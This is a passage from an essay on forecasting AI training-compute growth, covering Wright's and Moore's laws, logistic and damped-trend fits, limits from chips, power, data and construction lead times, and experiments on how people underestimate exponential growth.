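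The two leading laws are hard to separate because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose cost falls as e^(−at) and cumulative production x grows as e^(rt). Then t = ln x / r, and substituting this into the cost gives x^(−a/r), which is Wright's law with an exponent of a/r. For transistors, Lafond and colleagues report that the logarithm of cost fell by 0.498 a year while that of cumulative production rose by 0.582. The ratio is 0.856, and the exponent measured directly was 0.849. With either exponent, each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by about 45%.

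Uneven production would help to distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law, but cumulative production smooths out much of the unevenness because one poor year changes the total only modestly. When Lafond and colleagues tested both laws on 51 technologies, they used the true figures for future production in the Wright's law forecasts. Those forecasts were still only slightly more accurate than the Moore's law ones, and the two usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

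The laws give very different forecasts if investment slows. Suppose cumulative sales of AI computing power have been growing 2.5× per year and price-performance 1.49×. The exponent is then 0.435, so each doubling of cumulative sales raises price-performance by 35%. The table shows the gain in price-performance over the next five years.

| Annual sales over the five years | Gain under Moore's law | Gain under Wright's law |
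|---|---|---|
| Keep growing 2.5× per year | 7.3× | 7.3× |
| Grow 1.5× per year | 7.3× | 3.0× |
| Stay flat | 7.3× | 1.8× |

If Wright's law is right, then after a cut in spending buyers would get less computing power, both because they would spend less and because each dollar would buy less than the old trend implies. Extrapolating the spending and price-performance trends separately would miss the second effect.

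The evidence for that causal claim is weak. Nagy and colleagues had too few technologies whose production departed from exponential growth to test it. Cheaper products also sell better, so falling costs must cause some of the growth in production. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Magee and others which found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where experience, measured by patents, didn't grow exponentially. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) did find that Wright's law accounts for 79% of the variation in the cost of space launches, and 95% since the turn of the century, with costs falling about 21% each time cumulative payload doubled. But this fit favours Wright's law only if a plain time trend fits clearly worse.

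Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling for chips took more researchers than the last, which also suggests that progress would slow if funding stopped growing. Moore's law therefore seems a fair default only while investment keeps growing at its past pace.

### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

Neither law includes a ceiling. The usual curve with a ceiling is the logistic. Its growth rate falls in proportion to the room left, so the rate is k(1 − s), where s is the share of the ceiling already reached and k is the growth rate at the start, when s is close to zero. The ratio of what has been reached to what remains, s/(1 − s), therefore grows exponentially at the constant rate k.

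While s is small, s/(1 − s) is almost the same as s, so the curve looks exponential. The exponential it started on is always higher than the curve by a factor of 1/(1 − s). It is only 11% higher at a tenth of the ceiling and twice as high at half the ceiling. Between those two points s/(1 − s) rises from 1/9 to 1, which takes ln 9 / k years. For growth that began at 5× per year, k is ln 5, so the rise takes 2.197/1.609 = 1.37 years, or about 16 months.

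| Year | Share of ceiling reached | Growth over the past year | Exponential is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.2% | 4.9× | 1.02 |
| 0 | 10% | 4.6× | 1.11 |
| 1 | 36% | 3.6× | 1.6 |
| 2 | 74% | 2.1× | 3.8 |
| 3 | 93% | 1.3× | 15 |

Outside estimates of training compute can easily be wrong by a factor of two. A single new model would fall that far below the trend only once the curve was halfway to its ceiling. Averaging many models would reveal the slowdown sooner, but only a few models are near the top at any time. The ceiling could also be almost anywhere, because making it ten times higher would not visibly change the early data. It would delay the whole slowdown by only 17 months.

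Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) showed in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that it is hard to predict where a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, will level off even when the data contain no noise. Early data contain a lot of information about the initial growth rate but very little about whatever will later slow it. Three perfect measurements are enough to determine a logistic curve, but only if the process really is logistic. They gave the example of a quantity that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. Even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before that point would reveal nothing about the ceiling.

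A fitted logistic curve tends to put the midpoint, where growth starts to slow, close to the date of the forecast. Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as it developed, and the estimated midpoint kept moving forward with the current date until the epidemic reached its real midpoint. Forecasts of "peak oil" have followed a similar pattern. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert expected world production to peak between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak since then, but production has kept rising. A July 2020 paper that used a logistic curve predicted a total of 14 million coronavirus infections, but there had been at least ten times as many by September 2021.

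Logistic fits become useful later in a curve's growth. For *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis fitted logistic curves to some 35,000 simulated data sets. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling is within 20% of the true value with 90% confidence. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis estimated that he had also fitted at least 15,000 such curves to real data.

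These conditions are hard to meet for AI compute. Estimates of training compute have errors far above 10%, and nobody can tell whether half the range is covered without knowing the ceiling. The rule also assumes that the process is logistic, which Sandberg and colleagues doubt. With growth of 5× per year, the curve would go from the halfway point to 96% of its ceiling in two years, so waiting for the halfway point would leave little warning.

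### Guessing where the curve will bend

Assuming that a trend will bend isn't necessarily the safer forecast. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander accepted that every exponential must end but objected to placing the end wherever growth begins to feel excessive. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and successive editions of the World Energy Outlook forecast that additions of solar power would stop growing, but both trends continued.

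Alexander's main example is the length of the tasks that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. The research group METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to 15 of the models METR tested and put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The next model released did better than their curve allowed.

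Ge and colleagues' curve had fitted the past data far more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But the comparison isn't fair, as they acknowledged, because METR minimized errors on a logarithmic scale, while they minimized errors in the length itself. That lets the few newest models dominate their result. They also said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They were right that such forecasts are fragile, because a good fit of one curve to 15 models can't rule out the other.

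A better way to allow for a slowdown is to model its cause. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) relates METR's measure of task length to training compute instead of the date. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, the logarithm of task length rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, over about four orders of magnitude. Someone who expects compute to grow more slowly can put the lower rate directly into the forecast.

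Alexander proposed using Lindy's law for processes that nobody understands. Under this law, a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the law's simplest form, a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + x) chance of lasting at least x more. He dated the start of AI scaling to 2019, so T was seven years, and the chance that the trend would end within two years was 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

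The weakness of this rule is that its result depends on the chosen starting date. For AI training compute, counting from 2020 gives a 55% chance that the trend lasts another five years. Counting from AlexNet in 2012 gives 74%, though growth since then has not followed a single rate. For new compute, whose current rate dates only from 2024, the chance is below 40%. Lindy's law also assumes that we observe the trend at a random point in its life, which is doubtful when people notice trends because they have been unusually fast. The law is useful mainly as a check on anyone who is certain that growth is about to stop or will last for decades.

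### Forecasts that fade the trend

Another approach avoids choosing a date for the bend and weakens the trend a little in every period. Gardner and McKenzie (1985) introduced it in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*. They started from exponential smoothing, a standard method that keeps running estimates of a series' current level and trend and gives recent data the most weight. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with exponential growth.) The ordinary version adds the full trend for every period ahead. The damped version multiplies the trend by a number φ, between 0 and 1, once for each period, so the forecast for h periods ahead is

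level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × trend.

The sum in brackets never exceeds φ/(1 − φ), so the forecast levels off. New compute has been growing 2.5× per year, and applying the method to its logarithm gives the following results.

| φ per year | Growth in 5 years | Growth in 10 years | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damping) | 98× | 9,500× | none |
| 0.95 | 51× | 1,100× | 36 million× |
| 0.9 | 29× | 215× | 3,800× |
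| 0.8 | 12× | 26× | 39× |

The limit depends too heavily on the damping parameter φ to be a useful estimate of a real ceiling. Damping is a way to reduce average error over the next few periods.

The damped trend has a very good record for that purpose. Gardner and McKenzie tested it on 1,001 series from a forecasting competition organized by Spyros Makridakis. Twenty-five years later, McKenzie and Gardner (2010), in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, described it as well established after numerous empirical studies. Gardner's 2006 review, *Exponential smoothing*, concluded that applying a damped trend to every series was still difficult to beat. According to *Automatic method selection in exponential smoothing*, attempts to choose the best method for each series separately have failed to improve average accuracy.

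Part of the explanation is that the method doesn't always damp the trend. *Why the damped trend works* reports that fitting the method to data often produces one of its special cases, which range from a random walk to a trend that continues at full strength. The method estimates the amount of damping from the data, so it applies little to a series with a persistent trend.

The data series in forecasting competitions are mostly business and economic figures, and the forecasts usually reach only a few years ahead, so the results may not apply to computing. The hindcasts give only mild support for damping. Progress was slower than forecast at long horizons, which damping would help to correct, but forecasts up to eleven years ahead showed no significant bias. Nagy and colleagues also cite evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and damping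 would make forecasts of that growth worse.

Damping would have improved one past forecast and worsened another. OpenAI's trend of roughly 10× per year, extended from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, was about 510 times too high. Damping it would have made it 29 times too high with φ at 0.9, and about three times too high with φ at 0.8. Moore's 1965 forecast was too high by a factor of only two, and damping it with φ at 0.9 would have made it about nine times too low.

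People also damp trends when they forecast by eye, and whether they should depends on how persistent the trend is. Six years of data on AI compute are too few to estimate φ with any confidence, so a forecaster has to estimate it from other technologies, or from what is known about the chips, power and money that further growth would need.

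## Physical, economic and construction limits on further growth

Training compute has grown because chips have improved, training runs have become longer and developers have used more chips. Chips can probably keep improving for more than a decade, while runs may stop getting longer around 2027. The number of chips could keep growing quickly until about 2030, but by then the spending would be large even compared with the world economy.

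### How efficient chips can become

Almost all computer chips use a transistor technology called CMOS. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how many operations a CMOS chip could ever perform with one joule of energy. They added up the energy a chip needs to switch its transistors and charge the wires between them, plus the energy that leaks away. Their central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times what chips achieved at the time.

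Nvidia's GB300 performs about 1.1 × 10^13 4-bit operations per joule at its rated power of 1,400 watts, so the limit is about 440 times higher. This is more than the earlier factor of 200, even though chips have improved since 2023, probably because Ho and his co-authors had to estimate 4-bit speeds for chips without 4-bit arithmetic, such as the H100.

The efficiency of AI chips improved 1.28× per year from 2010 to 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024). At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take 21 years, or 16 years at 1.4× per year, the recent rate at the largest data centres. Chips are unlikely to reach a physical limit on energy efficiency this decade, but progress could slow well before that limit because each improvement takes more research than the last.

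Moving data between chips may become a problem sooner. Developers train a model on one batch of data after another, dividing each batch among thousands of chips. The chips have to exchange results before the next batch can start. Adding chips gives each one less arithmetic per batch but doesn't shorten the exchange much, so the chips spend more of their time waiting. Larger batches help, but beyond a certain size the extra data in each batch does little to improve the model.

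Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph modelled this in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024). For a three-month run, they found that chips start to lose a lot of time above about 10^28 FLOP, and that runs above about 10^31 FLOP are infeasible. The largest run so far took an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so growth of 4× per year would reach the lower threshold around the middle of 2028. Runs above that threshold would still be possible, but increasingly expensive. Longer runs would raise the threshold, and larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers might also raise it.

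### Dettmers and Fu on whether hardware gains are over

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that chips have almost stopped improving. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argued that smaller transistors improve arithmetic much more than memory, because data has to travel further to reach the arithmetic units as memories get larger. He wrote that engineers could easily build a chip that performs 10^19 operations per second, but couldn't supply it with data fast enough.

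In his view, performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as special units for multiplying tables of numbers, faster memory, and arithmetic on 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. He expected improvements in how racks of chips work together to run out in 2026 or 2027. Each further step in AI performance takes several times more compute, and if chips stop getting cheaper for the same performance, the cost soon becomes prohibitive. He expected scaling to continue for only one or two more years.

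Some of this is clearly right. The length of a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more, to a single bit. Nvidia's GB300 performs 50% more 4-bit operations per second than the GB200, but its memory delivers data no faster. The claim about 2018 is much weaker. On a measure that adjusts for the number of bits, the GB300 offers 2.3 times the performance per dollar of the H100, a chip from 2022. One-time gains have also kept arriving for decades. In 1975, Moore noticed that the largest source of progress was nearly used up, and he correctly predicted that growth would slow rather than end.

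Dan Fu, a researcher at the University of California, San Diego, and the AI cloud company Together AI, replied that developers waste most of the computing power they have. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Recent training runs, such as the one for DeepSeek-V3, often reached only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and chips that serve users often reach less than 10%. Fu also pointed out that the models of the time had been trained on older hardware, so nobody had yet seen what the newest clusters could do.

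Fu is right that some capacity goes unused, but the amount is limited. Raising utilisation from 20% to 40% would double the useful compute, equivalent to about five months of growth at 5× per year. Even 100% utilisation would add only a year's growth. Better software can therefore make up for slower hardware growth only briefly.

Dettmers's deadline is December 2027. Growth did not halt in the first of his two years, when the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6×. But much of that growth came from buying more chips, which can continue for a while even if each new generation is only slightly better than the last.

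### Why training runs should stop getting longer

A developer can also increase training compute by running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI examined 38 leading language models and found that training time had grown about 1.4× per year since 2020. But a long run commits the developer to the algorithms and chips available at the start, and a rival who starts later can use better ones.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed release date. Better algorithms and chips increase how much useful training a new run can do per month, at a continuous rate of g per year.

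1. A run that starts L years before the release uses methods that are L years old by then, so it works at a rate proportional to e^(−gL).
2. The run lasts L years, so the total useful training is proportional to L × e^(−gL).
3. This total is largest when its derivative, (1 − gL) × e^(−gL), is zero. The best length is therefore L = 1/g.
4. Epoch assumes that algorithms improve 3× per year and price-performance 1.35× per year. That makes g equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and L equal to 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

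The best length for a training run depends mostly on the pace of algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure. It would be 12 months if algorithms improved 2× per year, and less than 6 months if they improved 6× per year. Epoch's 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, leading runs would reach the ceiling in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may have reached it already.

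Developers may well choose training runs shorter than the 8.6-month ceiling. In this model, a six-month run does 94% as much useful training and uses the chips for 30% less time.

Once training runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× per year, unless developers make up the difference with more chips. The doubling time would lengthen from 5.2 to 6.5 months. After five years at the slower rate, training compute would be less than a fifth of what the old trend implies.

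### What Epoch's 2024 study found possible by 2030

More chips need factories to make them and electricity to run them. In 2024, Epoch studied whether training compute could keep growing about 4× per year until 2030. For each of four constraints, it forecast the supply in 2030, estimated how much one developer could devote to a single training run, and calculated the largest run this would allow. It assumed runs would last two to nine months.

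| Constraint | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest possible run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Delays within each training step | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP |

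The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible. Power was the tightest constraint, followed by chips.

Epoch estimated how much power such a run would need by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch expected chips to become four times more efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times longer, which together would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

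The estimate of supply is less certain. Epoch expected the capacity of US data centres to grow 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. It set aside 60 gigawatts for uses other than AI, which left 30. The largest company might have a third of that and devote 80% of its share to one run, which would give the run 8 gigawatts. Because the 30 gigawatts is the difference between two large numbers, small errors in either change it a lot. If total capacity grew 10% a year, only about 11 gigawatts would remain for AI, while at 20% a year about 60 would.

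The range for data is even wider. A common rule for using compute efficiently is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so D tokens can support a run of about 6 × (D/20) × D, or 0.3 × D² FLOP. Fifty times more data therefore allows a run 2,500 times larger.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the public internet holds only about 10^13 tokens of high-quality text. By the same rule, that would support a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and developers have already gone far beyond this. They can reuse text, add images and video, or train on AI-generated data. Generated data works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In other subjects, errors may build up from one generation of models to the next.

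### How the forecast is doing

Companies have secured power faster than Epoch assumed. The study allowed the largest company about 10 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2030. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Some outside analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have five or six gigawatts each by the end of 2026. The later figures are plans and forecasts, and neither company would use all its capacity for one training run, but they suggest that the study was cautious about power.

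Chip production is on course too. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installed compute grows 2.5× per year, it will reach about 780 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. The study's central estimate of 100 million for one training run would then be 13% of the total. The compute used in the largest training run has to grow about 3.5× per year to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, which is almost exactly its average growth rate since GPT-3.

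Estimates of the power needed for training have also risen. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) projected that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 1 to 5 gigawatts, and the 2026 edition raised this to between 4 and 16. The 2026 edition also said that US construction would probably support runs of around 10 gigawatts, which is less than the top of its range. It cited a survey in which the median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. At 2023 levels of generation, this is an average of about 35 gigawatts, so a single 16-gigawatt run would use nearly half of it.

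Even so, Bengio and colleagues concluded that compute is unlikely to be held below its current growth rate by energy or chip production before 2030 if investment continues. Their chip figures closely match those in Epoch's study, so their conclusion does not independently confirm that study's findings.

### Longer lead times

Even when more computing capacity is physically possible, it may take too long to build. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that growth will slow because larger projects require slower kinds of work. This increases the lead time, which is the time between deciding to build computing capacity and being able to use it.

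| What the developer has to do | Typical investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

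Edelman and Ho think investors will expand in steps and wait to see whether each one makes money, rather than commit to a thousandfold expansion at once, because a mistake on that scale would be ruinous. Longer lead times then lengthen every step. From the top of the table to the bottom, investment grows about 10,000-fold and the lead time grows by four to five years, or roughly one year per tenfold increase in investment.

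They estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2× per year. On that trend it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but they expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035. Accumulating delays could explain why the wait is five years longer, even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases. After n years' worth of growth on the old trend, compute has grown by 0.34n factors of ten. If each factor of ten adds a year to the time needed for a year's worth of growth, the next year's worth takes 1 + 0.34n years. Reaching $1 trillion requires 5.3 years' worth of growth, which would take about ten years in total.

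The article isn't consistent about the size of the effect. Its main estimate is a year per tenfold increase, but near the end it discusses a possible increase of "4 months instead of 8 months".

| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Date of a trillion-dollar cluster |
|---|---|
| None | late 2030 |
| 4 months | 2032 |
| 8 months | 2034 |
| 1 year | 2035 |

Growth in 2026 has been much faster than this argument implies. With a year of delay per tenfold increase, OpenAI's compute should have grown about 2× in the first year. Edelman and Ho based their original 2.2× on annual spending on compute. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic's spending reportedly doubled between the first and second quarters.

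Some construction has also sped up. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but Meta's current target is January 2028. They had allowed for exceptions, since xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days.

This doesn't refute the argument, because most of the sites that opened in 2026 were started in 2024 or 2025, and the longest lead times apply to factories that nobody has needed yet. The laboratories also avoided the delay by renting finished data centres, which involves almost no lead time but adds nothing to the world's supply of computing power. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

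### When the largest laboratories run out of room

OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply only until they use most of it. Epoch AI estimates that they had 1.74 million and 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a combined share of about 18% of the 16 million that were probably in operation. The five largest laboratories together had 6.1 million, or 38%. These shares are rough, and *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (Epoch AI, 2026) acknowledges some guesswork, especially about how Google and Meta divide their chips between AI research and other work.

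If two laboratories together have 20% of the world's compute and grow it 4× per year while the total grows 3×, their share rises by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, their compute can hardly grow faster than the total.

You called this a naive illustration, and the growth rate it assumed for the world now looks high. If the world's AI compute grows 2.6× per year, as it did in the year to November 2026, the two laboratories would need all of it in 3.7 years. At that rate, if all five laboratories grew 4× per year from their 38% share, they would need all of it in a little over two years. Long before then, they would have to outbid other customers, many of whom have long-term contracts. The owners of the chips could also keep more for themselves. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of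 the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Once the laboratories can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, their own compute can keep growing 4× per year only if the world's total does too. With price-performance improving 1.3× to 1.5× per year, spending on AI chips and data centres would have to grow about 2.7× to 3.1× per year. You expected this spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it is $1 trillion in 2027 and grows 2.7× per year, it will reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output. Even at the recent growth rate of 70% per year, it would reach $4.9 trillion in 2030.

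Moore made this argument about chip sales in 1995, and it is hard to avoid for the same reason. Compute could escape this limit only if the economy itself grew much faster, which some people expect AI to cause. You therefore concluded that compute growth "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

You's forecast is compatible with that of Bengio and his co-authors, who considered whether anyone could build and power enough chips by 2030 but left open whether anyone would pay for them. The trouble that You expected towards the end of the decade was in finding that money. Together, their estimates make rapid growth until about 2029 plausible and continued growth at the same rate through the 2030s very unlikely.

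### How much growth is left if spending stays flat

If spending stopped growing, installed compute would still increase, because companies would keep buying chips and those chips would keep getting better. This is one argument against expecting progress to hit a wall.

Installed compute grew 2.6× over the past year, so that year's purchases make up 62% of the total. The table estimates how much growth would remain if spending stayed at that year's level and no chips went out of use. Installed compute starts at 1.

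| After | No improvement in chips | Price-performance grows 1.3× per year | Price-performance grows 1.5× per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 years | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 3 years | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| 5 years | 4.1 | 8.2 | 13 |

If installed compute instead kept growing 2.6× per year, it would reach 119 times today's level after five years. Flat spending would leave the world with about a tenth of that, even if chips improved rapidly. Retiring every chip after five years would subtract only 1 from the last row, because today's chips would by then be a small part of the total in most cases.

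The slowdown would also be gradual. If chips improve 1.3× per year, installed compute grows 1.8× in the first year and 1.4× in the fifth. However, the right-hand columns may be too optimistic, because Wright's law implies that chips could improve more slowly once sales stop growing.

### Demand, shortages and local opposition

Investors will keep increasing spending only if customers want the additional compute, and so far customers seem to want more than they can get. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens per second a large open model, Kimi K2.6, could generate on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which make up about 40% of the world's AI compute. The estimates ranged from 500 million to 20 billion, depending on how much text the model had to read for each request. Epoch tested its calculations against 111 real measurements and found that chips achieved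 about 65% of their theoretical speed in arithmetic but only 30% in moving data from memory. Those figures reflect both Dettmers's bottleneck and Fu's unused capacity.

The supply of tokens was growing about 3.4× per year, while the number that Google and other companies processed was growing about 10×. At those rates, even a fivefold surplus would disappear in 18 months. Epoch warned that its demand figures are imperfect, because they mix cheap small models with expensive large ones and because lower prices account for some of the growth. Usage can't outgrow supply for long, so companies have to raise prices, limit usage or move customers to smaller models. Anthropic, for example, reduced its quotas at peak hours.

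Strong demand weakens one part of the lead-time argument, that investors will hesitate because they don't know whether AI will be profitable. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But demand can't make a chip factory open sooner, and it could fall quickly if customers found they were getting too little for their money.

Local opposition is a newer obstacle. People who live near proposed data centres in the US often object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. Companies can often build elsewhere, so this opposition is more likely to delay construction than to limit the total amount built. It would matter more if it led states or the federal government to restrict construction.

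### What a compute slowdown would do to forecasts of AI capability

A slowdown in compute would hurt AI progress most if better algorithms also depend on compute. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker assume they do in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model predicts METR's measure of task length.

1. Task length depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Ten times more effective compute makes tasks about 2.8 times longer.
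2. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Over time, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. One estimate puts this multiple at about 0.95.
3. If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth rate of task length is therefore proportional to that of compute. Halving one halves the other.

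Under OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model implies that AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the doublings they need come after the slowdown.

The projected delays depend on the assumptions. Results for the Llama and Qwen models give some evidence that extra compute helps less at larger scales. Allowing for this increases the projected delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. Including human researchers' work makes only a small difference, because halving the growth of compute would then cut the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%.

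The model starts from a doubling of task length every seven months, but recent progress has been faster. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months. If they are right, AI will pass more milestones before any slowdown begins, so the delays will be shorter. The faster pace also fits the model poorly, because the growth of OpenAI's computing power, about 4× per year in 2024 and 2025, did not accelerate enough to explain it.

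Whitfill and his co-authors' model also rules out AI systems speeding up their own development without more compute. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about algorithms in *From AGI to ASI*. They expect that even if investment stopped growing, chips would still improve about 1.5× per year and algorithms about 3×, for a combined 4.5×. In Whitfill's model, compute growth of 1.5× per year would eventually support algorithmic progress of only about 1.5×, for a combined 2.2×. Over five years, effective compute would grow about 1,800-fold at the first combined rate and about 50-fold at the second.

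Kaplan's account of how much Anthropic gained from better algorithms is inconclusive because Anthropic's total compute was growing rapidly at the same time.

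## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

Even if computing power keeps doubling, people can badly misjudge how much it will grow. Psychologists have studied this error since the 1970s. In most of their experiments, participants learn how a quantity has grown so far and guess what it will be later, without a calculator.

### The pollution index

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the best-known experiment in 1975. They showed participants an index of pollution for five successive years, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to guess its value five years later. This index grows about 2.7× per year, slightly faster than new compute, which has been growing 2.5× per year. If the growth continues, the correct answer is about 22,000. Two-thirds of participants gave less than a tenth of the correct value, and 90% gave less than half.

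They described the answers with a model that has two parameters. Suppose a quantity starts at κ and grows at a rate of ρ per year, so its true value after t years is κ(1 + ρ)^t. In the model, people expect it to be

ακ(1 + ρ)^(βt).

Someone with no bias has α = β = 1. If β is below 1, the person treats t years of growth as if they were only βt years. An α above 1 raises every answer by the same factor, which partly offsets the resulting underestimate.

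For the pollution index, κ is 148, 1 + ρ is about 2.72 and t is 5. With β at 0.2 and α at 1, the person treats five years of growth as one and expects 148 × 2.72, or about 400. The true value is 55 times as large, because the index doubles 7.2 times and the person has allowed for only 1.4 doublings. Because β multiplies the exponent, the error is larger when growth is faster or lasts longer.

A follow-up experiment found values of β even closer to zero. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, gave 128 psychology students series that grew by between 2.7× and 5× per year. Students who saw five numbers had a β of 0.07, so their answers hardly depended on the growth rate. When the series grew 2.7× per year, they typically expected the last number to increase about 2.9-fold, while the correct increase was 55-fold. When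 it grew 5× per year, they typically expected an increase of about 3.5-fold, while the correct increase was 600-fold.

Wagenaar and Timmers ran the experiment mainly to find out whether more data would help. They showed the same rise from 3 to 148 as three numbers (3, 20, 148), five or seven. The table compares the students' typical answers, calculated from the lines that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to them, with the results of two simple methods the students might have used. One method extends the last step in a straight line, and the other fits the simplest polynomial through all the numbers, which is a quadratic if there are three.

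| Numbers shown | Typical answer | Last step extended in a straight line | Simplest polynomial | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 780 | 404 | 737 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 440 | 520 | 2,625 | 8,100 |
| 7 | 320 | 580 | 4,035 | 8,100 |

More numbers made the forecasts worse, although either method would have improved them. Wagenaar and Timmers thought people judge growth from the first few differences in a series. These differences are smaller when the numbers are closer together in time. The first step is from 3 to 20 in the shortest series but only from 3 to 5 in the longest. If they are right, a table of quarterly chip sales could make growth look slower than a table of yearly sales.

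### Hamann's critique and the later evidence

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, argued that the increasingly cited 1975 study is seriously flawed and that researchers have repeated its errors for decades. The case for exponential growth bias therefore shouldn't rest on that study.

The 1978 follow-up has problems separate from Hamann's critique. The students who saw five yearly numbers had to predict the series' value after another five years, which is 22,000 for the slowest series. But Wagenaar and Timmers analyzed the answers as if they had asked about four more years, for which the correct value is 8,100. This doesn't change the conclusion, because the typical answer of 440 is far below both values.

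More seriously, the students had to work out for themselves that the growth was exponential. In three-quarters of the problems, Wagenaar and Timmers added a constant of about 100, 200 or 300 to every number. With 100 added, the series becomes 103, 107, 120, 155, 248, which no longer grows by a constant percentage. Students who had just seen several series like this had little reason to look for a constant percentage in the next one. They also had only 20 seconds per problem.

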